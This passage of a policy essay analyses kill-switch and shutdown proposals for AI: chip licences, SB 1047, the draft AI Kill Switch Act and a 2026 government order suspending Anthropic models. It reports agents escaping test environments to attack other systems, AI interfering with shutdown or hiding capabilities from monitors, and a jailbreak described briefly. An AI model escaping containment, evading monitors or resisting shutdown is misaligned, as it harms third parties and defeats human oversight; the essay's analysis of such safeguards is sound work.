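Longer licences give more protection against an outage but make remote disablement slower. Suppose each chip holds a week-long licence, which its operator renews every day. The network could then be down for most of a week before any lawful chip stopped, but an authority that wanted to stop a dangerous training run might also have to wait a week. With a one-day licence, the authority could stop the run within a day, but a one-day network failure could also stop lawful chips. No licence length avoids this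 trade-off, because the chip stops receiving licences whether the authority refuses to issue them or the connection fails.

Restarts make outages worse because, in the embedded design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. A data centre recovering from a power cut would need new licences before it could compute anything, and it would stay idle if the same accident had cut its network link. The firmware version could ideally store several unused licences for this situation, but it would still lose whatever remained of the licence in use.

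Both designs also depend on chips that resist tampering and on authorities that keep their root keys safe.

### Dividing the power to sign

One safeguard is to require several authorities to sign each licence. Petrie suggests, for example, that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign, so that a single leaked key would not be enough to license a forbidden chip. However, this rule also makes lawful chips easier to disable.

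Suppose that n authorities each hold a key, and that a chip accepts a licence once any k of them have signed it. A thief who wants to license a forbidden chip needs k keys. To disable a lawful chip, n − k + 1 authorities only have to withhold their signatures, since at most k − 1 then remain to sign. If four of five must sign, any two can disable the chip. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. With five authorities, the choices are:

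| Signatures required | Keys needed to license a forbidden chip | Authorities needed to disable a lawful chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Ansari mentions a proposal under which all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments would have to approve operating licences. Requiring all of them to agree would let any one government stop the chips by withholding approval, even though it sounds like the most cautious rule. Under the majority rule, it would take three governments out of five to stop them.

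Ansari also discusses the opposite safeguard, in which several independent jurisdictions would have to agree to disable a chip. In a simple licence design, this means requiring fewer signatures to license a chip. If four of five governments must agree to disable a chip, any two can license it, even if the other three want to stop it.

Sharing the power to sign helps protect against accidental outages if the threshold is right. Suppose each authority's signing service is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A scheme with one authority would be unable to issue licences 1% of the time. A scheme requiring four signatures out of five would fail only when at least two services were down at once, about 0.1% of the time, while one requiring all five would fail about 5% of the time. Political refusals are less likely to be independent, since allied governments may well refuse together.

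Ansari finds no prototype of multiparty cryptographic control and rates it as speculative, the lowest of four grades of feasibility. One open question is what should happen when a signatory does not respond. An attacker who cuts off a signatory can obtain its approval if silence counts as approval, or help stop lawful chips from running if silence counts as refusal.

### Who would control other countries' chips

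Ansari's paper classifies 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. It rates remote disablement as politically speculative and still in need of technical research and development. Ansari considers the main objection political rather than technical, because concentrating the power to disable chips would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable. A few countries, above all the United States, dominate the production of advanced chips, so importers would depend on those countries' goodwill. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states but cannot switch them off. Some proposals would distribute the authority to disable chips, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

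This is another form of the jurisdiction problem in "Keys Under Doormats". Disabling a chip reveals no secrets, but losing service could be just as serious for a country that runs its hospitals or armed forces on imported computing. Ansari reviewed published work, so the evidence doesn't show how particular governments would respond. The Chinese government has already objected to a milder idea. It summoned Nvidia to a meeting in 2025 over an American proposal to put tracking and positioning functions in exported chips, according to BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*.

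The government that controls the mechanism could also misuse it. Ansari, drawing on earlier research, warns that dominant AI companies might capture the regulator, or that authoritarian governments might abuse their control. Anyone who gained control of the mechanism, including an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might be able to disable a large amount of computing at once. This could cause severe financial losses, and could hurt people if essential services depended on the chips. The case for remote disablement is therefore strongest for risks that are both extreme and urgent, and much weaker for routine enforcement.

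### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, a week after the Chinese summons, Nvidia published its objections in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Nvidia's arguments deserve an answer on their merits, even though the company had a commercial interest in reassuring buyers.

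Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes built-in controls that could disable chips remotely "without user knowledge and consent". It argues that such controls would help hackers, create single points of failure and destroy trust in American technology. It largely equates kill switches with secret backdoors, though several of its points apply only to the backdoors.

Secrecy is one of them. A licence scheme could hardly be kept secret from the owner, who has to obtain each renewal. The post cites the quick response of governments and companies to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and says that companies should fix vulnerabilities, not create them. But those flaws were accidental. A licence check would be a documented function, which becomes a vulnerability if the wrong people can control it or its code contains mistakes.

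It is less clear whether the owner would have consented. The owner would know about the licence check, but might have no way to buy a comparable chip without one. Like the buyer of a Clipper telephone, the owner would also have no say when the authority later decided to use its power.

The company's comparison with Clipper is weak. Clipper gave government agencies the content of calls, which a licence does not. The company also says that researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the flaw that Blaze found let the chip's users escape wiretapping. His finding better supports the argument that a mandated control may not work against the people it targets.

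Nvidia is right that the scheme would create a single point of failure, even if it were completely open, because every chip would depend on the authority's keys, staff and servers. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design make it harder to run a chip without a licence, but every block still needs the same authority's approval. Requiring signatures from several authorities would spread the dependence, but a high threshold would also let a small group of them stop the chips.

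The warning about hackers applies better to a command design than to a licence scheme, since whoever steals the command key can stop chips directly. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which is again a command design. Under a licence scheme, the car would need a new code from the dealer every week, and would stop if the dealer went out of business.

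The post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic management among the uses of Nvidia's chips. A switch in those machines could put lives at risk. CNAS would apply licences mainly to the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover, which would leave out much of that equipment. But it leaves room for limited mechanisms on consumer chips if those come under export controls. Essential services may also depend on software that runs in a data centre.

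Nvidia also calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. That description fits the embedded design best, because nobody can replace the authority's public key after manufacture. Nvidia rejects the comparison with remote wipe on phones because the phone's owner controls that feature, and applying the four questions leads to the same conclusion on that point.

### The proponents' reply

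A second CNAS report, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), had answered some of these objections eight months before Nvidia's post. It does not advocate "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and says that offline licensing does not imply one. Licences could give users consistent and predictable access, and issuing them could require the agreement of several companies and governments. The report names Clipper's key escrow as an example of what to avoid, and maintains that well-designed mechanisms need no secret monitoring or insecure backdoors.

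The reply answers the charge of secrecy but is less convincing about shutdown. The authority cannot stop a chip until its licence expires, but if licences last a day, this is still remote shutdown with up to a day's delay. Petrie presents that power as an advantage, because a regulator could withhold new licences if dangerous capabilities came to light. The delay gives the operator some time to save work, move it elsewhere or go to court. To be predictable in the way CNAS describes, the scheme would also need rules that oblige the authority to renew licences except on stated grounds. Those rules would have to be legal ones, since nothing in the chip could force the authority to sign a new licence.

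The first CNAS report also says that once the most powerful chips have the necessary features, governments could hold those features in reserve to respond rapidly to new threats. That would create a standing capability, as CALEA did in telephone networks, and later governments could use it for purposes the original government did not intend.

Supporters of licences expect them to allow more trade. If the authority could make a smuggled chip useless, the United States might allow sales to countries it would otherwise refuse because of the smuggling risk. Petrie adds that owners would probably prefer occasional reporting and licence renewals to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips directly. Both arguments concern whether exceptional access would be worth having, and neither shows that licences are not a form of it.

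Journalists have not kept to CNAS's distinction. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* calls the operating licence the "proposed ultimate kill switch". Some campaigners for controls on exported chips do not want a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* agrees with Nvidia's slogan that chips should have no kill switches, and points out that the location-checking bill it supports explicitly does not require them.

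### Answers to the four questions

In these proposals, the power to disable or license chips would belong to a regulator, the chip's maker or a group of governments, all of them outsiders to the chip's operator. Petrie argues that makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, but that they could distribute licences from their existing servers. If a cloud company held the only signing key for its own chips, to protect them against theft, it would be both the authority and the operator, so nobody would have exceptional access.

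**Can they use it without an act by the operator?** They can. Under a command design, the chip stops without the operator doing anything. Under a licence design, the operator's staff have to forward the chip's requests and load the licences, but refusing to do so only brings the shutdown closer. This differs from the cooperation that CALEA requires, where an employee's refusal prevents a wiretap. The operator can prevent the shutdown only by getting the authority to sign a licence.

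The mechanism stops or slows the chip. It doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, because the nonce is a random number and the licence is a signature. An authority might ask for information about the owner, location or purpose before it signs, but that is a reporting duty attached to the licence. If the blocks in an embedded design ran out of allowance at different moments, the chip might give wrong results before it stopped, so a usable design would have to shut down cleanly. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or workloads, which would give the authority some control over what the chip does as well as whether it runs.

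**Would it exist without the mandate?** Parts of it already do. CNAS cites Intel On Demand and IBM's Capacity on Demand as commercial "operating licenses" that allow remote deactivation of certain chip features. Their customers chose a product with paid extras, and losing an extra is very different from losing the whole chip because a government disapproves of its owner. Nvidia also introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining in its own products in 2021. Petrie thinks these were probably harder to build than a licence check, because the chip had to detect the type of work. The mining limits are a precedent for the engineering, but they were fixed and did not make the chip depend on someone's continuing approval.

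The maker's firmware signing key is a closer precedent for the power to disable chips remotely, since the maker could sign a version that stops its chips. But the operator of a data centre usually decides whether and when to install new firmware. A mandatory licence would remove that choice, because a chip would stop within days if its owner did nothing. Most of the risk of an outsider shutting down lawful chips would therefore come from the mandate.

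## Full shutdown capability held by the developer

Full shutdown is a developer's ability to stop training and running a model it controls. The law only requires that this capability exist and work, and the developer keeps control of it. An operating licence for chips, by contrast, would give an outsider power over the operator.

California came close to enacting such a duty in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the bill was amended ten times before it passed at the end of August, according to the California Legislature's record. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The bill also contained a separate shutdown duty for companies that rent out large clusters of chips, which would have given control of the shutdown to someone other than the model's operator.

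### The final text

The version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models". These would initially have been models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

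Before starting to train a covered model, its developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as the end of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- the operation of a covered model controlled by a developer
- the operation of all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with lighter fine-tuning and copies combined with other software, so a developer could not escape the duty by duplicating a model. The main limit on the duty was that the developer had to control the model, and the bill did not define control. A developer plainly controls a model on its own servers, and presumably one on servers it rents. It is less clear whether it would have controlled a model that a cloud company hosted under licence and offered to its own customers, because the developer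 might have had a contractual right to end the service but no technical means of doing so.

When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If an electricity company used the model to help balance its grid, the developer would have had to consider how a sudden stop would affect the power supply. This clause applied only to using the shutdown capability, so the developer still had to build it. The clause also did not forbid a harmful shutdown, which might still do less harm than leaving the model running.

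The developer also had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. It chose these conditions itself, but had to include them in a written safety protocol that it was required to follow, review every year and publish with redactions. The state attorney general could ask to see the unredacted version.

The final text gave the state no means of shutting down a model itself. The attorney general could sue for an injunction, and a court could presumably have ordered a developer to shut down a model, but the developer's staff would have had to carry out the order. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a first violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million.

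Earlier versions gave the state a larger role. The California Legislature's draft of 16 April 2024 expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights. It also required a new state office to advise on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. The final text contained neither provision. It required developers to describe when they "would enact" a shutdown, whereas the April draft referred to conditions that "would require" one.

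### How the definition changed

The April draft defined full shutdown much more broadly. It covered all copies and derivatives of a model on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones. The draft did not specify which person. It could have been the person carrying out the shutdown, but the bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, so the words could also be read to cover every copy in the world.

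On that wide reading, a developer that published its weights would have needed a way to stop a copy on a stranger's computer. It could have tried to release the model with software that ran it only with authorization from the developer's server, but the stranger could have removed the check or loaded the weights into other software. The duty would then have effectively banned publishing the weights of covered models. If somebody had invented a check that the stranger could not remove, it would have been exceptional access, because the developer could have stopped a system that someone else was running.

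By 5 June the definition covered only machines in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a cluster operator. It also exempted models that people received under a licence granted without discretion or separate negotiation. This seems to describe an open licence, which offers everyone the same terms, but the text didn't say so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the exclusions were hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

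The committee proposed a simpler definition. It wanted to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself, and to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. According to the analysis, open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The proposed wording still had a gap, since it covered only derivatives the developer controlled but referred to the original as "a covered model", without the same limit. The final text added "controlled by a developer" to that phrase as well.

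The investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were among the bill's critics. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered the claim that the "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI. He called the phrase "evocative but misleading" and said he had never intended the duty to reach models outside a developer's control. That is a fair description of the later text, but the April draft was ambiguous enough to give critics good reason to worry.

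The narrower definition protected open models but left a gap in the bill's coverage. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies of published weights that other people used. Somebody who fine-tuned such a copy for less than $10 million had no obligations either. A published model could therefore run on thousands of computers with nobody required to be able to stop it, unless it ran on a large rented cluster.

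The bill addressed that danger earlier, by forbidding a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It also required protections against theft of the weights, but if they were stolen anyway, the developer could not shut down the stolen copy.

### What a full shutdown involves

The bill left the method to developers. In practice a shutdown involves stopping training, stopping inference, revoking access and finding all the copies.

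Scheduling software spreads a large training job over thousands of chips, and an engineer can normally cancel the job with a command. Chips often fail during long runs, so developers commonly set the software to restart a broken job from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The engineer also has to turn off these restarts. The checkpoints remain, so the developer can resume training later and lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

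Stopping inference takes a little more care. A popular model runs as many identical copies on servers in several places, behind a gateway that checks customers' requests and passes them on. Closing the gateway cuts off customers almost at once, but the company's own staff and automated tools may still reach the model by another route, so engineers also have to set the management software to run no copies. If they only switched off the servers, the software might treat this as a fault and start replacements.

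A model that carries out tasks by itself, as an agent, may also hold passwords or access tokens for other systems, and may have started programs there that keep running after it stops. A thorough shutdown would revoke those tokens and the credentials that staff or automated tools could use to restart the model.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. Such an agent still depends on its developer's servers for inference unless it has copied its weights elsewhere. If it hasn't, the developer could stop the agent by stopping inference, but programs it had left behind may keep running.

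The hardest part of a full shutdown is probably finding all the copies. Besides the public version, a developer may have old checkpoints, test versions, customers' fine-tuned variants and backups. The final definition required these copies to stop operating but did not require the developer to delete them. Even so, a developer that does not know where all its copies are can't be sure that none is running.

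A developer that serves a model from its own or rented machines already has most of this capability. It cancels failed training runs, takes servers down for repairs, retires old models and suspends customers who break its rules. If it rents machines, the cloud company's control panel lets it turn them off. The bill would mainly have added a requirement that shutdown be complete and fast, which might mean keeping an up-to-date list of copies, having someone with authority on call at night, and rehearsing.

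### The duty on computing clusters

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with very fast connections, a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second and the ability to train AI. A cluster with the minimum capacity would need about 11.6 days to perform the 10²⁶ operations that defined a covered model, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum.

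Under the final text, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or run models under the customer's control. The April version had applied this duty "in the event of an emergency", but the final text dropped those words and did not say when the operator should use its power. The June version had mentioned only resources for training a covered model.

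The bill required only developers to consider critical infrastructure and to write down the conditions for a shutdown. This is a weakness, because a cloud company often knows less than its customer about what a system does and who relies on it. The company could stop a thousand machines without knowing that some of them supported a hospital.

This second duty would also have closed part of the gap around published weights. If a large customer ran a downloaded model on a rented cluster, the cloud company could have stopped the machines even though the original developer could not. Neither company could have stopped people running the same model on their own small systems.

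### Four questions, two sets of answers

| Question | Developer's duty | Cluster operator's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | The developer, which also runs the model | The cloud company, which owns the machines but does not run the model |
| Can they use it without an act by the model's operator? | No, because the developer is the operator | Yes |
| What does it do? | Stops training and inference | Stops the customer's machines and whatever is running on them |
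| Would it exist without the mandate? | Mostly | Mostly |

The developer's duty to maintain a full shutdown capability is not exceptional access, because no outsider can use that capability. The duty is closer to a requirement that a factory have an emergency stop button for its own machinery.

Businesses that build products on the model are in a weaker position. If a hospital runs a scheduling tool that sends requests to the model, the developer is an outsider that can disable the tool by withdrawing the model. But the hospital would depend on the developer even without SB 1047, because it buys the model as an online service. The bill protected such businesses mainly through its clause on critical infrastructure.

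The cluster duty meets the strict definition of exceptional access if the system is the customer's model, because the cloud company is an outsider to that model and can stop it without the customer's cooperation. However, a company that rents out computers can normally already suspend an account, for instance when a customer does not pay, so most of the power comes from owning the machines. The government would still have needed the cloud company to act, which is similar to its position under CALEA.

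The objections to key escrow about concentrated targets and jurisdiction therefore also apply to this duty, but not those about confidentiality. Those risks would only partly have come from the bill, because developers could already shut down their models and the bill would have made shutdown faster and more complete.

### Would the switch help attackers?

A critic could object that any mandated off switch adds to a system's attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in or cause harm. The natural reply is that SB 1047 gave no new party access, because the developer could already stop its own models.

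The reply is correct about who may use the switch but does not fully answer the security objection. Before such a mandate, a developer might divide its controls among several teams, with separate credentials for training, customer service and each region. The easiest way to make a shutdown fast and complete is to combine those controls. Someone who stole credentials and could previously have stopped one group of servers might then be able to stop all of them, as apparently happened with employee devices at Stryker.

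How much the risk grows depends on the design. A developer could require two employees to approve a shutdown and issue credentials that can stop a model but cannot copy or alter its weights. Someone who stole only those credentials could interrupt the service until the developer restarted it, or delay a training run. That would be serious if essential services relied on the model, but an attacker who obtained the weights could do more lasting damage, because the developer could not recover the stolen copy. Attackers would have reason to seek access to the weights whether or not the law required a shutdown switch.

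The written conditions create a smaller problem. If a company announced that a particular alarm would trigger a full shutdown, an attacker could try to set off the alarm instead of stealing a password. SB 1047 allowed developers to redact the published protocol where reasonably necessary for public safety. Auditors and the attorney general could still obtain the full text, so more people would have known how the switch worked, though none of them could have operated it.

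The objection is therefore a good reason to design the switch carefully, but it does not make the developer's duty a form of key escrow. Unlike the owner of a Clipper telephone, a developer under SB 1047 could have refused to cooperate, though it might then have faced a lawsuit. Whether a government should be able to compel cooperation is a separate question, raised in the debates over the AI Kill Switch Act and a June 2026 federal directive to Anthropic.

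### California after the veto

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should act before a major catastrophe, but he wanted an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report shaped another bill by Wiener, SB 53.

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a proposed amendment under which developers would disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. The analysis stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to keep that ability. A developer could therefore have complied by disclosing that it could not shut the model down.

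SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, does not require a shutdown capability. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists its main duties as publishing a safety framework, being more open about catastrophic risks and reporting certain incidents. The Governor of California's summary (2025) also mentions whistleblower protection and civil penalties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a choice of transparency over restrictions on control or capabilities.

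The idea of a mandatory switch returned in September 2026, after the incidents with escaped agents. Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a switch, outside safety evaluators and wider incident reporting. Kuang reported that the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session. The order "does not require a shutoff yet", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

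On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would, among other things, ensure "emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI", according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). California therefore appears to have no shutdown mandate in force. If the bills require only a plan, they could demand less than SB 1047, which required developers to have a working shutdown capability and to describe in writing when they would use it.

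## Government orders to use the developer's switch

Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided when to use its own off switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to use its switch. The Secretary would have no password and no connection to the developer's servers, so such an order would not be exceptional access by the strict definition. For people who rely on a model, though, it may matter little whether an official turned it off or told the developer to. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026 without a new law. It sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours two of the company's models were offline worldwide.

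### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), they did so two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it.

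Lieu's office published the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in a draft dated 13 July. Broadband Breakfast's summary of the version introduced ten days later gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

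- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk
- shut the system down

When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

The draft would let the Secretary identify accounts and use patterns that pose a risk, either of a serious incident or of a violation of any law or the company's own terms of service. It does not say how the Secretary would learn about such users. It also leaves unclear whether, before a formal order arrived, the company would have to suspend everyone the Secretary named or could choose whether to. A use pattern is harder to act on than an account, because the company would have to search its customers' activity for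 matches. The Secretary would not see the content of that activity under this clause, but the company might have to examine it on the government's behalf.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

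Read literally, the revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, earned nothing in 2025, so nobody could have ordered its shutdown under the bill before 2027. The Secretary could close this gap through the annual updates the bill requires to the definitions of covered companies and systems. The Secretary would then decide who can receive the orders as well as issue them.

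### Incidents, orders and appeals

An emergency order requires a "covered incident" outside structured testing. The draft lists four kinds:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
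- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the target as systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The fourth category is much broader, covering any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of harm. Agents do this fairly often in small ways, for instance by working around a restriction to finish a task. A company would have to report each covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it, and any such incident could justify an order.

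The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the breach that preceded it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident happened during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the model was unreleased. Even if a lawyer argued that an agent which has escaped onto the internet is no longer in a test, an unreleased model would still fall outside the bill.

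The emergency procedure would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model weights and operating records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
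4. The Secretary verifies compliance, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection, and reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as refused, so a model could stay off for seven days before the company's request failed by default. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court could presumably suspend the order before the seven days were up, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no date on which an order expires.

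Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's covered revenue in 25 days. The Secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty, and weigh factors such as good faith. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

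### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners used it for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that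 Commerce sent the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American users, whom the directive did not mention. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, almost three weeks after it went offline.

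The two sides disagreed about what had justified the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

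Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases of the most advanced models.

Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That makes the government's alarm easier to understand, though Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep this particular capability from attackers. Anthropic did not respond in either statement to Sacks's claim that it had refused to fix the problem or withdraw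 the model.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The company also promised the government expanded early access to some future models, significant computing power for testing and research, and faster warnings about jailbreaks. It described some of these commitments as continuing earlier cooperation, so the order may not have caused all of them, but having its best product offline weakened Anthropic's negotiating position.

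### Was the order legal?

The letter's legal basis was not public when Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about it three days later. He thought Commerce was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover some technical information as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. *The Captured Exception*, on the blog harmoniousdiscourse, similarly describes the June letter as a single page that required an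 export licence before any foreign national could use the models.

The strength of the government's case depends on what it was controlling. The case is clearest for model weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

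Commerce could instead treat certain answers from the model as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but blocking a customer who asks for something harmless, such as a recipe, would be harder to justify.

The broadest theory is that any remote use of the model is an export. Rozenshtein doubts this, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. If the broad theory fails, the government would have to argue that it needed to block every foreign user because Fable's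 filters were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court settled the matter in its case. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit against the government by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models. Customers like Legion lost a service they had paid for, but the 48-hour petition in the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help them, because only the company that receives an order could use it.

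The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order. A tester who tricks a model into revealing software flaws does not obviously cause a covered incident, and on a literal reading, Fable 5 was too new to meet the revenue test. The draft bill also doesn't limit the government's use of export controls, so an official who found its procedures inconvenient might still be able to use that older power, which has fewer procedures.

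### The European power to restrict or recall

The European Union has a similar power, but it takes more steps to use. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines from August 2026.

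Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold what the law calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Providers also have a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days (two weeks) to respond, although the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. By comparison, Anthropic's entire dispute with Commerce lasted less than three weeks.

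For AI systems, the law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also covers products customers already have. The difference is small for an online model, because the provider can stop both new supply and existing use by switching off its service in Europe. The difference matters far more for published weights, because a provider can remove its download page but cannot recall other people's copies.

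### An order compared with a switch

A government order and a technical switch can both make a model unavailable to its users. They differ mainly in what happens before the model becomes unavailable and in who else could misuse them.

| | Order to the developer | Switch held by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer has to know, because its staff do the work | The developer may find out when the model stops |
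| Refusal | Possible, at the risk of fines or a lawsuit | Impossible |
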